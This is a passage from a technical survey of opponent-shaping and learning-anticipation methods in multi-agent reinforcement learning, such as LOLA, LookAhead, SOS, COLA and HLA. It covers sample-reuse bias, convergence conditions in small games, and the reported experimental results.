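A related error comes from evaluating a new policy on the same data used to choose it. Suppose two actions each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent tries each once, then switches entirely to the one with the higher reward, picking at random after a tie. Even with correct weighting, the old data give an average estimate of ¾ for the new policy, whose true expected reward is ½. *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that importance sampling overestimates the value of a policy optimised on the same stored experience. Adding a correction called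 BIRIS to two standard actor-critic methods improved their results on simulated control tasks. Those tests involved ordinary policy learning, but the single-batch version of LIRPG also evaluates the new policy on the data used to choose it.

### Biased critics and missing terms

A critic can bring the dependence back even when the episodes are separate. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) examines this for methods in which the outer parameters affect which episodes the inner learner sees. The exact gradient then includes a sampling correction, which multiplies the score of the inner data by the return of the updated policy. Subtracting a baseline from that return normally leaves the correction's average unchanged, but not if the baseline comes from a critic fitted to the inner data, because the baseline and the score then depend on the same data. Sharing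 one critic between the two levels saves computation but biases the gradient estimate in this way.

Many programs avoid the problem by leaving out the sampling correction. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this biases the meta-gradient and sometimes harms learning, but the variance of the unbiased estimator is often the larger problem.

LIRPG with a single policy update needs no sampling correction, because its reward function cannot change an episode that the agent has already played, whereas LOLA needs the correction from the first step.

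### Playing again after the update

Yang and colleagues evaluate each MetaGrad update on new episodes from the updated policies and call this online cross-validation. The episodes from before the update act as training data and the new ones as validation data. Yang and colleagues contrast this with earlier single-agent meta-gradient methods, whose outer updates used episodes that the updated policy had not generated.

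Collecting new episodes with the updated policies solves most of these problems. The states, later actions and teammates' choices all come from those policies, so no weights are needed. The errors in the new episodes are also independent of the errors in the old ones. If the evaluation itself is unbiased, the estimate for a reward or payment function with one inner update is then correct on average for the update the agents actually made.

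Using a separate batch for evaluation requires less extra sampling than the usual objection assumes when the agents actually carry out the inner update, because they have to play with their new policies anyway to collect data for the next one. MetaGrad uses that same batch for its evaluation, so it needs only one extra batch over a whole run instead of twice as many. LIRPG could do the same by postponing each reward update until the next episode arrives, but it would have to keep the previous episode in memory.

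In *How Should an Agent Practice?* (2019), an agent alternates between matches, where the task reward counts, and practice, where it learns from an intrinsic reward. The agent can evaluate a practice update by playing the next match or by reweighting data from the previous one. Reweighting is less necessary in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, because each policy in an agent's simulated lifetime generates a new episode before the next update.

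Yang and colleagues also use PPO's clipped objective for the outer update. The clipping has little to do with correcting for old data, because the weights start at 1 when the episodes are new. It has no effect on the first step and could only limit further steps on the same batch.

Reuse across several updates is harder to defend. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Faster Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning based MAC Protocol* (2023) trains wireless devices to develop rules for sharing a channel. Each device updates its policy after every episode but updates its reward function only at the end of a "lifetime" of many episodes. The correct outer gradient would require a new lifetime with the final policies, but the method reweights the recorded one instead. The earliest episodes need the largest correction because the policies that produced them differ most from the final ones. Ten updates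 that each move a probability by 0.01 in the same direction add up to the change of 0.1 that left one agent with 14% of its data after 50 steps.

### Off-policy DiCE

A LOLA agent has a stronger reason to reuse episodes. Its inner updates are predictions, so episodes played against an opponent's predicted policy are extra data that the real agents would not otherwise collect. The fully separated estimator in Liu and colleagues needs even more episodes, up to 3K + 1 batches for K inner steps, because it draws different ones for the predicted step, the mixed derivative, the Hessian and the outer gradient.

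For their experiments, Liu and colleagues combined DiCE, the objective that a program can differentiate repeatedly, with importance weights. Off-policy DiCE replaces DiCE's multiplier with a product over both agents' actions:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( Πₖ≤ₜ π¹(aₖ¹ | sₖ) π²(aₖ² | sₖ) / ( μ¹(aₖ¹ | sₖ) μ²(aₖ² | sₖ) ) ) rₜ² ].

Here μ¹ and μ² are the policies that generated the episode. If they are the agents' current policies, treated as constants when differentiating, the product equals 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary DiCE. If they are older policies, the product gives each reward an importance weight that covers the episode from its start up to that reward. Differentiating the product once with respect to each agent's parameters gives LOLA's usual product of scores, multiplied by that weight. The weight corrects for changes in both the states and the two agents' actions, so it avoids the bias of per-action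 weights.

The method pools inner-loop episodes from earlier iterations with the current batch to predict agent 2's step more accurately, which reduces the compositional bias. The outer gradient still uses new episodes, so importance weights are used only in the prediction, and the evaluation stays separate from it.

In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, Liu and colleagues turned sample reuse on or off separately for the predicted parameters and for the derivative through the predicted step. Reuse improved returns when applied to either part or both. The main text describes these results only qualitatively, so they are better evidence that reuse helps than of how much it helps.

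The benefit depends on how old the episodes are. In a game of 100 rounds, if both agents' probabilities have moved from 0.5 to 0.6 in every round, the weight on the last reward has a mean square of about 2,550. If they have moved only to 0.51, the mean square is about 1.08. Liu and colleagues warn that the user must limit how far the old policies differ from the current ones, or the weights will add more variance than the extra episodes remove.

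Whether reuse helps also depends on how the program combines the batches. Suppose it averages a new batch equally with an old one of the same size whose mean squared weight is 7.1. The variance of the result is roughly (1 + 7.1)/4, or about 2, times that of the new batch alone. Equal averaging reduces the variance only if the mean squared weight is below 3. Weighting each batch in inverse proportion to its variance would instead give a variance about 12% lower than that of the new batch alone.

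Single-agent research has the same difficulty. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) attributes the slow convergence of ordinary policy gradients to noise that persists because every update uses only new samples. Reusing past episodes can reduce that noise, but plain importance weights may add a lot of noise themselves. Off-policy DiCE involves two changing policies and requires the old action probabilities of both. A LOLA agent that only observes its opponent would have to estimate the opponent's past action probabilities for every earlier policy whose episodes it reuses.

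## When are these updates stable?

Learning-aware updates do not always converge, even with exact gradients. They can bring agents to an equilibrium that naive learners spiral away from, but also push them off an equilibrium where naive learners would stay. Two games with one parameter per agent show both effects.

### A game where prediction helps

In the game with returns V¹ = −xy and V² = xy, naive learners move away from the equilibrium at the origin. Suppose each agent predicts the other's next step. Agent 2's gradient is x, so agent 1 expects y to become y + ηx and its own return to become −x(y + ηx). LookAhead holds the predicted y constant and gets the gradient −y − ηx. LOLA with all terms differentiates the whole expression and gets −y − 2ηx. For agent 2, LookAhead gets x − ηy and LOLA gets x − 2ηy.

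Let k be 0 for naive learning, 1 for LookAhead and 2 for LOLA. A step of size δ then gives

x′ = (1 − kδη)x − δy and y′ = (1 − kδη)y + δx.

When we square and add these, the terms in xy cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the origin by

(1 − kδη)² + δ².

With both step sizes at 0.5, the factors are:

| Update | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1² + 0.25 | 1.25 |
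| LookAhead | 0.75² + 0.25 | 0.8125 |
| LOLA, all terms | 0.5² + 0.25 | 0.5 |

The original two-term LOLA also has a factor of 0.8125, because its shaping correction equals LookAhead's anticipation correction in this zero-sum game.

Each correction pulls the agents towards the origin, but one that is too large overshoots it. If δ and η are equal, LookAhead converges when they are below 1, and LOLA with all terms converges when they are below about 0.87.

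### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues designed a game in which shaping hurts both agents. Two people sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and pedal with efforts x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Their returns are

V¹ = 2x − (x + y)² and V² = 2y − (x + y)².

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but the tandem moves smoothly only if one pedals backwards. With s = x + y, both naive gradients are 2 − 2s, so naive learners can stop at any point on the line s = 1.

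LOLA agents do not stop at s = 1. The mixed second derivative of V² is −2 and the slope of V¹ in y is −2s, so agent 1's shaping term is η × (−2) × (−2s) = 4ηs, and agent 2's is the same. At s = 1 the direct and anticipation terms are zero, but both shaping terms are 4η. Letcher and colleagues leave out the step size and write the shaping terms as the vector (4, 4).

Both agents therefore pedal harder. In the Taylor form, the three terms add up to 2(1 − 2η) − 2(1 − 4η)s, which is zero at

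s = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η).

For η = 0.1, this is 4/3. Both agents always change their efforts by the same amount, so x − y stays constant. If they start with equal efforts, each earns s − s², which is 0 under naive learning (s = 1) and −4/9 under LOLA (s = 4/3). From any other start, each still earns 4/9 less under LOLA than under naive learning. Letcher and colleagues found that LOLA's average losses were 4/9 in 300 training runs with this step size.

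The claim that LOLA makes both agents worse off for any step size is true wherever LOLA converges, but in this game LOLA does not converge when η is 0.25 or above.

Hutter derived the fixed points of exact LOLA, which are at s = (1 − 2η + 4η²)/(1 − 2η)². This value is about 1.31 for η = 0.1 and grows without limit as η approaches 0.5. At η = 0.5, each agent expects the other to cancel any extra effort completely, so pedalling harder appears to carry no penalty.

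The trouble arises because each LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner, who would respond to harder pedalling by easing off. This assumption is correct when the partner is naive. With δ = η = 0.1, the pair then settles into a pattern where the LOLA agent raises its effort by 0.025 at every step and the naive learner lowers its own by the same amount, so the LOLA agent's return keeps growing. When both agents use LOLA, each waits for the other to ease off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

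### LookAhead's convergence theorem

LookAhead, which omits the shaping term, stays at any point where every agent's own gradient is zero, because the predicted steps are then zero too. Letcher and colleagues proved that, for any number of agents, it also converges to such a point from nearby if the point is a stable fixed point and the step size is small enough.

At a stable fixed point, the agents' gradients are zero and the matrix H is positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every direction u. H is the Jacobian of the gradients of the agents' losses, L = −V. Under this condition, if the agents move slightly away from the point, their gradients never push them further in the same direction.

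Stability is a different requirement from Nash equilibrium. If both agents earn −xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by moving alone. But both can gain without limit if one raises x while the other lowers y. The origin is a strict saddle, meaning H has an eigenvalue with a negative real part there. Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead agents starting from random parameters near a strict saddle almost never converge to it.

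The convergence proof looks at one step near the fixed point. LookAhead multiplies the agents' deviation from it by

I − δ(I − ηHₒ)H,

where Hₒ contains only the parts of H that link different agents. If a + ib is an eigenvalue of (I − ηHₒ)H, the corresponding part of the deviation shrinks when

δ < 2a/(a² + b²).

This is possible only if a is positive. In the xy game, the eigenvalues of H are ±i, so a is zero and naive learning fails at every step size. LookAhead's prediction changes the eigenvalues to η ± i, and the condition becomes δ < 2η/(1 + η²). H can pull the deviation inwards, rotate it, or do both. When H only rotates the deviation, the prediction turns part of that rotation into an inward pull.

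The theorem assumes that H is invertible and that the losses have three continuous derivatives. Invertibility is the more restrictive assumption. It usually fails for neural networks, and it fails in the tandem game, where the fixed points form a line. A direct calculation shows that LookAhead still converges in the tandem game for step sizes below 0.5.

Letcher and colleagues do not say how small the step size must be, but Song, Wang and Zhang (2019) give an explicit limit for repeated matrix games in *Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games*. Their algorithm, GA-SPP, is LookAhead applied to action probabilities, with two safeguards. It moves predicted probabilities back into the valid range if they fall outside it, and it shortens the prediction if the agents' policies have stopped changing but still differ from the predicted ones.

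Two GA-SPP agents converge to a Nash equilibrium from any starting policies if δ and η are both below 1/(R₁ + R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the gaps between each agent's highest and lowest payoffs. This holds for all two-player games with two actions each and for two-player zero-sum games of any size. For the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the threshold is 1/6, and the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game is mutual defection.

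Song and colleagues also state, but omit the proof, that this holds when one agent predicts and the other is naive. The claim cannot hold for all the step sizes they allow. In the xy game, one step by such a pair multiplies areas in the (x, y) plane by 1 − δη + δ². If η = δ, this factor is 1, and the agents circle the origin forever. The updates are stable only if the predicting agent assumes a step longer than the actual one. Matching pennies behaves the same way near its equilibrium. Zhang and Lesser's earlier result for a single predicting player avoids the problem because it takes δ to be infinitely small.

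### Stable Opponent Shaping

LookAhead is stable but does not shape the other agents' learning. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) adds back a fraction p of the shaping term and recalculates p at every update. The SOS gradient is g + pc, where g is the LookAhead gradient and c is the full shaping term, each covering all the agents.

The first criterion limits p when the shaping term points against LookAhead. If c · g is negative, the limit is

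p₁ = min(1, a|g|² / |c · g|),

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. Otherwise p₁ is 1. This guarantees that the combined gradient still points partly in LookAhead's direction.

The second criterion reduces shaping near fixed points. Let ξ be the agents' naive gradients combined into one vector. If its length |ξ| is below a threshold b, also between 0 and 1, then p₂ = |ξ|²; otherwise p₂ = 1. SOS uses the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

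Suppose the tandem agents are at s = 1.1 with η = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5. Each agent's LookAhead gradient is −0.16 and its shaping term is 0.44, so LOLA would push s further from 1. The first SOS criterion gives p₁ ≈ 0.18. Both naive gradients are −0.2, so the second gives p₂ = |ξ|² = 0.08. SOS scales the shaping term by the smaller value, so each agent's gradient is −0.16 + 0.08 × 0.44 ≈ −0.12, which moves s back towards 1.

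Letcher and colleagues proved that, for small enough step sizes, SOS converges locally to stable fixed points and almost surely avoids strict saddles nearby. Close to a fixed point, p shrinks so quickly that SOS behaves like LookAhead. They also proved that if SOS converges, it converges to a fixed point of the original game, which rules out LOLA's behaviour in the tandem game.

The proofs hold for any choice of a and b, but in practice b can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. The shaping term fades near every fixed point, including bad ones such as permanent defection. Letcher and colleagues therefore set b to only 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

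They tested SOS in three settings:

- In 300 runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS and LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, with average rewards close to −1 per round. Naive learners, LookAhead and two other methods designed for stability mostly defected.
- In the tandem game, SOS agents reached the line s = 1 in every run, with average losses of 0.
- In a generative adversarial network that had to reproduce several separate clusters of points, naive learning kept collapsing onto some of them. SOS covered all the clusters. LookAhead did so only much later, while LOLA covered them early but often drifted away again after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations.

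Self-interested agents may still have reason to prefer LOLA. Hutter first changed SOS so that each agent calculates its own p, because a shared p requires coordination. In 100 runs of the tandem game, two SOS agents earned more than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent. LOLA was the better choice whichever algorithm the other agent used, so choosing between the algorithms was a prisoner's dilemma.

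### Would correct predictions solve the problem?

Letcher suggested that LOLA might move away from fixed points because it models other LOLA agents as naive learners. If so, agents that predict each other correctly should stay at them.

*Recursive Reasoning in Minimax Games* (Liu and Pavel, 2022) studies agents that predict each other's steps without trying to shape them. The agents repeat LookAhead's reasoning, so each responds to the other's predicted step, then to the other's response to its own predicted step, and so on. Liu and Pavel proved that these predictions converge if the step size is below 1/(2L), where L is an upper bound on how quickly either agent's gradient changes with the parameters. In the limit, each agent responds to the parameters the other will have after the update.

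In the xy game, this means solving x′ = x − δy′ and y′ = y + δx′ together. Each update then multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1/(1 + δ²), which is 0.8 at δ = 0.5 and below 1 for every step size. Repeated prediction reaches this solution only when δ is below 1, so larger steps require solving the equations directly. The method also preserves fixed points, because agents with zero gradients correctly predict that neither will move.

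Higher-order LOLA repeats the prediction with shaping included. Willi and colleagues call two update functions f¹ and f² consistent if each is the LOLA step against the other:

f¹(θ¹, θ²) = η ∇₁[ V¹(θ¹, θ² + f²(θ¹, θ²)) ],

and likewise for f². They proved that if the updates and their derivatives converge as the order increases, the limit is consistent. But the updates may not converge. In the tandem game with η = 1, the nth-order update is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s), which roughly doubles with each order. Solving the recursion for other step sizes shows that it converges only for η below 3/8. This fits the paper's measurements, in which higher orders became more consistent at η = 0.3 but not at 0.5.

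COLA (Consistent LOLA) avoids the recursion by training two small neural networks to output the updates. It adjusts the networks until the two sides of each consistency equation match across randomly sampled parameters, which requires only second derivatives of the returns. In the tandem game with η = 1, the remaining error was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA. The networks were less accurate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. At η = 0.03, COLA's error was 0.16, while ordinary LOLA's was 0.002. At η = 1, COLA's error was about 1, compared with 381 for fourth-order LOLA.

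Consistency makes convergence more robust in the xy game. The only linear consistent updates multiply the squared distance from the origin by (1 + η²)/(1 + 2η²)² at each step. At η = 0.5 this factor is about 0.56, slightly worse than LOLA's, but it keeps falling as η grows, whereas LOLA and SOS diverge when η is above 1.

Consistency does not restore the fixed points of the tandem game. Willi and colleagues proved that no linear consistent updates preserve more than one of them. The consistency equations have two linear solutions at every step size. Under one, the combined effort s oscillates more and more widely. The other brings the agents to s = (1 + √(1 + 8η))/2, where each earns 2η less than at s = 1. For η = 0.1, each loses 0.2, compared with 0.44 under ordinary LOLA, so predicting each other correctly removes only about half of the loss.

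The following table compares the methods when δ = η. The last column assumes that the agents start with equal efforts.

| Update | Converges in the xy game | Converges in the tandem game | Tandem return at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Never | Below 0.5 | 0 |
| LookAhead | Below 1 | Below 0.5 | 0 |
| Taylor LOLA | Below 0.87 | Below 0.25 | −0.44 |
| LOLA of unlimited order | Below 0.71 | Below 0.375 | −0.20 |
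| Consistent updates, solved directly | Any step size | Any step size | −0.20 |

LOLA's incorrect opponent model only partly explains why it can fail to preserve fixed points. Consistent agents model each other's learning correctly, but they keep LOLA's assumption that the other agent's step responds to parameters the first agent is still choosing. Repeated LookAhead drops this timing assumption and preserves the fixed points.

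Economists have studied similar equilibria since the 1920s, under the name "conjectural variations". *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (Calderone, 2023) characterises the consistent equilibria for two players with approximately quadratic costs.

COLA often produced good outcomes for both agents, but only when η was large. In the ultimatum game, it was the only method that reliably reached the fair split at a high η, and every method reached the unfair split at a low η. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with every method defected at η = 0.03. At η = 1, COLA agents learned a noisy form of reciprocity and came close to the best total reward.

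Chicken is a harder test because each of two drivers wants the other to swerve. At high η, Taylor LOLA and SOS agents crashed, but COLA and exact LOLA agents swerved. Hutter also found that two agents trying to shape each other in chicken could both get the worst outcome. These experiments used at most five parameters per agent, and Willi and colleagues leave open whether COLA works with large networks.

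### Shaping first, converging later

A method that displaces equilibria could still be useful for choosing between them. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, propose using the shaping term early in training to steer agents towards a good equilibrium, then phasing it out. They build on a proof that ordinary policy gradients converge once the agents are close enough to a sufficiently stable equilibrium, but the proof does not determine which equilibrium the agents approach.

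The method is based on Meta-MAPG, which differentiates through an agent's own future updates as well as the other agents'. This adds correction terms, weighted by λ, that move the equilibrium by an amount roughly proportional to λ. The region from which the proof guarantees convergence grows if the corrections themselves pull towards the equilibrium. In the xy game, the shaping terms are −ηx and −ηy, so they meet this condition. In the tandem game, they are 4ηs for both agents and grow with s, so they do not meet it.

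The theorem describes a region, centred on the displaced equilibrium, from which convergence to that equilibrium is guaranteed. The full set of starting points that converge to it may be much larger, and need not grow by the same amount as the guaranteed region.

Once the agents are inside the guaranteed region of the original equilibrium, the algorithm reduces λ to zero. If they stay in that region, they converge to the original equilibrium with probability 1, even with noisy gradients. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite. λ must also fall fast enough that the sum of λ times the step size is finite.

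Shcherbinin and colleagues tested the idea in Stag Hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Of 441 starting policies on a grid, 27.0% led to cooperation with ordinary policy gradients and 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. Making the ordinary updates as large as Meta-MAPG's did not eliminate the difference.

In a separate comparison with 100 random starts, the shaping term accounted for the whole improvement in Stag Hunt and most of it in the iterated prisoner's dilemma:

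| Corrections used | Stag Hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 8% |
| Own learning only | 27% | 8% |
| Others' learning only | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

Phasing out the corrections made little practical difference in Stag Hunt. Over 80 runs, 42.5% reached cooperation with the phase-out and 41.25% without it.

The results with neural networks were weak. In one task based on the cooking game Overcooked, agents that used only the shaping correction had the highest average score, 4.77, but nearly all of that came from one of the 25 runs, which scored 117. The median score was zero for every method.

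### Conditions for stability

Whether a learning-aware update settles at an equilibrium of the original game depends on four main conditions:

- Both step sizes must be small compared with how strongly the agents' gradients depend on each other. For repeated LookAhead with n agents, Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the predictions settle down if the step size is below 1/(L(n − 1)), so the guaranteed range shrinks as the team grows. They also claim that learning converges with a finite number of prediction levels, but this cannot include a single level, which is naive learning. The xy game at step size 0.5 meets their conditions, yet naive learners diverge.

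- The assumed learning rule must be roughly right, though LookAhead tolerates large errors in η. In the xy game with δ = 0.5, two LookAhead agents converge for any η between about 0.27 and 3.73. For LOLA, even a perfect prediction does not guarantee stability, as COLA's result in the tandem game shows. Changing how a network represents its policy also changes the effective η, which is the problem POLA addresses.

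- The local curvature must favour the equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues' theorem requires an invertible, positive semidefinite H. Liu and Pavel's condition for repeated LookAhead is weaker, because strong interaction between the agents can outweigh unfavourable curvature in their own returns. This can make a bad point attractive. If V¹ = −xy + 0.1x² − 0.1y² and V² = −V¹, either agent would gain by leaving the origin alone, but with δ = 0.5 the method still converges there.

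- The agents must start close enough to the equilibrium, except in special cases such as Song and colleagues' matrix games. The theorems for LookAhead and SOS do not say how close. Phasing out the shaping term helps only if the agents have already arrived: when Shcherbinin and colleagues did so at a fixed time in the Overcooked task, none of the 25 runs learned it.

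## Does anticipating a teammate's learning help a team with a shared reward?

Small naive steps take a team with a shared reward to a local optimum, so anticipation can help only by reaching an optimum faster or by reaching a better one. It can also do harm. *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues, 2023) proved this with a game in which two teammates only have to make the same choice.

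### A coordination game

Each agent picks one of two actions. Both earn α if their choices match and k if they differ, where α is positive and k is zero or negative. The difference g = α − k, called the regret, is what a mismatch costs the team. Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose the first action, and measure both from one half, so that u = p − ½ and w = q − ½. The shared return is then

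V = 2guw + (α + k)/2.

The shared reward is high when u and w have the same sign. Agent 1's naive gradient is 2gw and agent 2's is 2gu, so each naive learner moves towards the side its teammate favours.

If agent 1 uses LookAhead, it expects w to become w + 2ηgu, so its gradient is 2gw + 4ηg²u. If it uses LOLA with all terms, it differentiates 2gu(w + 2ηgu) and gets 2gw + 8ηg²u. In both cases the extra term pushes agent 1 further towards the side it already favours, because agent 1 expects agent 2 to follow.

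Let c be 0 for naive learning, 4ηg² for LookAhead and 8ηg² for LOLA. For very small steps, both agents then follow

du/dt = cu + 2gw and dw/dt = 2gu + cw.

Adding the two equations shows that the sum u + w grows at the rate c + 2g. Subtracting them shows that the difference u − w changes at the rate c − 2g. These rates are the eigenvalues of the system. If the second is negative, disagreement dies out. If it is positive, disagreement grows and the agents can end up with opposite choices. This happens for LookAhead when g exceeds 1/(2η) and for LOLA when g exceeds 1/(4η). For naive learners the rate is −2g, so they coordinate at any regret. (The only exception is a start with p + q exactly 1, from which they drift to the midpoint.)

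Suppose the reward is 1 for a match and −3 for a mismatch, so g = 4, and let η = 0.1. The deciding eigenvalue is −8 for naive learners, −1.6 for LookAhead and 4.8 for LOLA, so only the LOLA agents can miscoordinate.

At p = 1 and q = 0, the team earns −3. Agent 1's naive gradient is −4, so it would start to switch. If it expects q to rise by 0.4, its gradient is −0.8, and it still switches. LOLA's shaping term adds 3.2, which makes the gradient 2.4, so agent 1 stays. Agent 2 stays for the same reason, and each waits for the other indefinitely, much like the riders in the tandem game.

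The theorem shows that miscoordination can occur, but not that it is common. In this example, with small steps and uniformly random starting probabilities, the LOLA agents end up mismatched from about 9% of starts. This share approaches one half as g grows, because each agent then settles on the action it initially favored.

When teammates share a return, the anticipation and shaping corrections are equal to first order, and in this game LOLA is exactly LookAhead with η doubled. LOLA's wider range of failure here therefore comes from the size of its correction, regardless of which term supplies it. Bighashdel and colleagues instead attribute it to agents that try to shape teammates who do not follow.

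To first order, a LOLA agent in any two-agent team performs gradient ascent on V + η|∇₂V|², the current return plus the gain it expects from its teammate's next step. LookAhead does the same but gives the second term half the weight. That term is large where the teammate has much to gain by changing its policy, such as where a mismatch between the agents carries a large penalty.

### Ranking the agents

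Hierarchical Learning Anticipation (HLA) removes the deadlock by giving the agents ranks. With two agents, one update goes as follows:

1. The leader predicts the follower's naive step and computes a LOLA gradient through it.
2. The leader proposes new parameters, one step of size η along that gradient.
3. The follower computes its own gradient at the leader's proposed parameters, which it treats as constant.
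4. Both agents move along their gradients with step size δ.

The leader therefore shapes the follower's learning, while the follower only anticipates the leader's. In a larger team, the program computes the agents' steps in order of rank, starting with the highest. Each agent predicts the steps of all lower-ranked agents, from the lowest up, and takes the steps proposed by higher-ranked agents as given. A team of n agents needs n(n + 1)/2 step calculations, and the top agent needs nth derivatives of the return because the predictions are nested.

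With the ranks, each agent correctly assumes who adapts to whom, but the predictions still aren't exact. The leader predicts how the follower would respond to the leader's current parameters, but the follower actually responds to the proposed ones. The proposed move is also larger than the leader's real move if η is larger than δ.

In the coordination game, HLA's eigenvalues are 6ηg² ± 2g√(1 + 9η²g²). Their product is −4g², so one is always negative and the agents coordinate at any regret. At the mismatch above, the leader stays put, as a LOLA agent would, but the follower's gradient is now strong enough to make it switch.

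A simpler arrangement has the same property. If one agent uses LOLA and the other is naive, the product of the eigenvalues is also −4g². The follower's anticipation is therefore unnecessary for this result. The following values are for g = 4 and η = 0.1:

| Pair of learners | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Both naive | 8 | −8 |
| Both LookAhead | 14.4 | −1.6 |
| Both LOLA | 20.8 | 4.8 |
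| One LOLA, one naive | 16.6 | −3.8 |
| HLA | 22.1 | −2.9 |

Naive learners solve this game too, so to show a benefit, Bighashdel and colleagues made it harder by adding a safe third action between the other two. The agents receive 10 if both choose the first action or both choose the last, 2 if both choose the middle one, and k if one chooses the first and the other chooses the last. Every other combination gives 0.

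An outer action earns (10 + k)/3 on average with a teammate that chooses at random, and the middle action earns 2/3. Once k falls below −8, the middle action has the higher average, and naive learners increasingly settle for it. Researchers use the term relative overgeneralisation for agents choosing actions that work with an untrained teammate and never learning the ones that would work once the teammate is trained.

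Over 500 random starts, LookAhead and LOLA agents miscoordinated when regret was high, while naive learners drifted to the safe action. HLA agents earned the highest reward at every level of regret tested.

The leader's correction draws it towards the outer actions, because the squared length of the follower's gradient is 100 + k² if the leader commits to an outer action but only 4 if it commits to the middle one. The follower then matches the leader's action. Two LOLA agents are drawn outwards in the same way, but they may go to opposite ends.

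This is the clearest case of a team gaining from a learning-aware update. It does not isolate the effect of shaping, because a LookAhead leader with twice the η would have the same correction to first order. The experiments also used exact derivatives in one-shot games.

### Predicting actions instead of parameters

Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Action Anticipation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended HLA to larger tasks with a framework called OffPA2. OffPA2 predicts how a teammate's action in a given state will change, without predicting the teammate's policy parameters.

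Each agent has a deterministic policy μⁱ(s), which outputs an action, and a critic Qⁱ(s, a¹, a²), which sees every agent's action during training. Agent 1 predicts that agent 2's action will change by

Δa² = η̂ ∇_{a²} Q²(s, a¹, a²),

then adjusts its own action to raise Q¹(s, a¹, a² + Δa²). The LookAhead version holds Δa² constant. The LOLA version differentiates it with respect to a¹, and in the HLA version only leaders do so. For discrete actions, the program uses a smooth approximation that it can differentiate.

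The mixed second derivative is now taken with respect to the two agents' actions, so with five possible actions per agent it is a five-by-five matrix, however large the policy networks are. Computing it from the critic instead of from a product of the two agents' scores avoids much of the sampling noise. But the critic is trained to match returns, and it can do this well and still have inaccurate second derivatives.

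The first theorem derives the prediction. In state s, a step of size η changes agent 2's parameters by η∇μ² ∇_{a²}Q². Multiplying this by the sensitivity of the action to the parameters gives, to first order,

Δa² = η|∇μ²|² ∇_{a²}Q²,

so η̂ stands for η|∇μ²|². Strictly, a single number is enough only when the action is one-dimensional. Otherwise the factor is a matrix that can change the direction of the predicted move. The derivation also considers one state at a time, whereas a real update averages over many states and changes the action in all of them.

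The second theorem shows that, for a small enough η̂, some real parameter step would produce the predicted action. Neither theorem shows that the prediction improves a team's return. Bighashdel and colleagues tuned η̂ for each task and found that some values did worse than no anticipation.

For agents with separate interests, the main comparison was with LOLA-DiCE in Exit-Room, a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma with image inputs. On three levels of increasing difficulty, the OffPA2 version of LOLA reached normalised rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.93, while LOLA-DiCE reached 0.91, 0.68 and 0.56. Predicting one learning step added 24% to the training time per iteration for the OffPA2 version and 139% for LOLA-DiCE.

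The paper also argues that predicting parameters multiplies the computation for backpropagating through the policy by the computation for backpropagating through the critic. The two amounts actually add, because backpropagation goes through one network and then the other, so the measured times are better evidence of the saving.

### Team results with OffPA2

The first team test was a version of the three-action game in which the agents move. Two agents each approach one of three landmarks without being able to see each other. They earn 2 for meeting at either green landmark, 0.4 for meeting at the grey one, and −20 for going to different green ones. Only the HLA version consistently found the best outcome.

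The baselines were three versions of MADDPG, an actor-critic method whose critics take all agents' actions as input. None of them predicts a teammate's learning step. The first is standard MADDPG, the second evaluates each update with the teammates' current actions instead of stored ones, and the third models how teammates would respond to an action.

Six further tasks used simulated particles and robots whose joints are controlled by different agents. On the scale below, 0 is the score of agents trained with a single-agent method and 1 is the score of a fully centralised controller. Each figure is the average of five runs.

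| Task | Best MADDPG version | HLA, fixed random ranks | HLA, ranks by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Physical Deception | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Predator-Prey | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Walker | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Reacher | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Physical Deception and Predator-Prey also contain an opponent, which used ordinary MADDPG throughout. In the last column, the agent whose actions have the largest shaping term becomes the leader. Fixed random ranks account for most of the improvement, so choosing the leader by its shaping term adds little.

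The rest of the gain is harder to attribute. Followers respond to updates that their leaders have already computed, which might help even if no leader predicted or shaped anything. Bighashdel and colleagues did not test that arrangement or run the LookAhead and LOLA versions on these tasks. The results support HLA as a whole, but they don't show that differentiating through a teammate's step is the part that helps.

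### K-Level Policy Gradients

Reddi and colleagues reported gains without any such derivative. Their method, KPG, repeats the following calculation for k from 1 to K:

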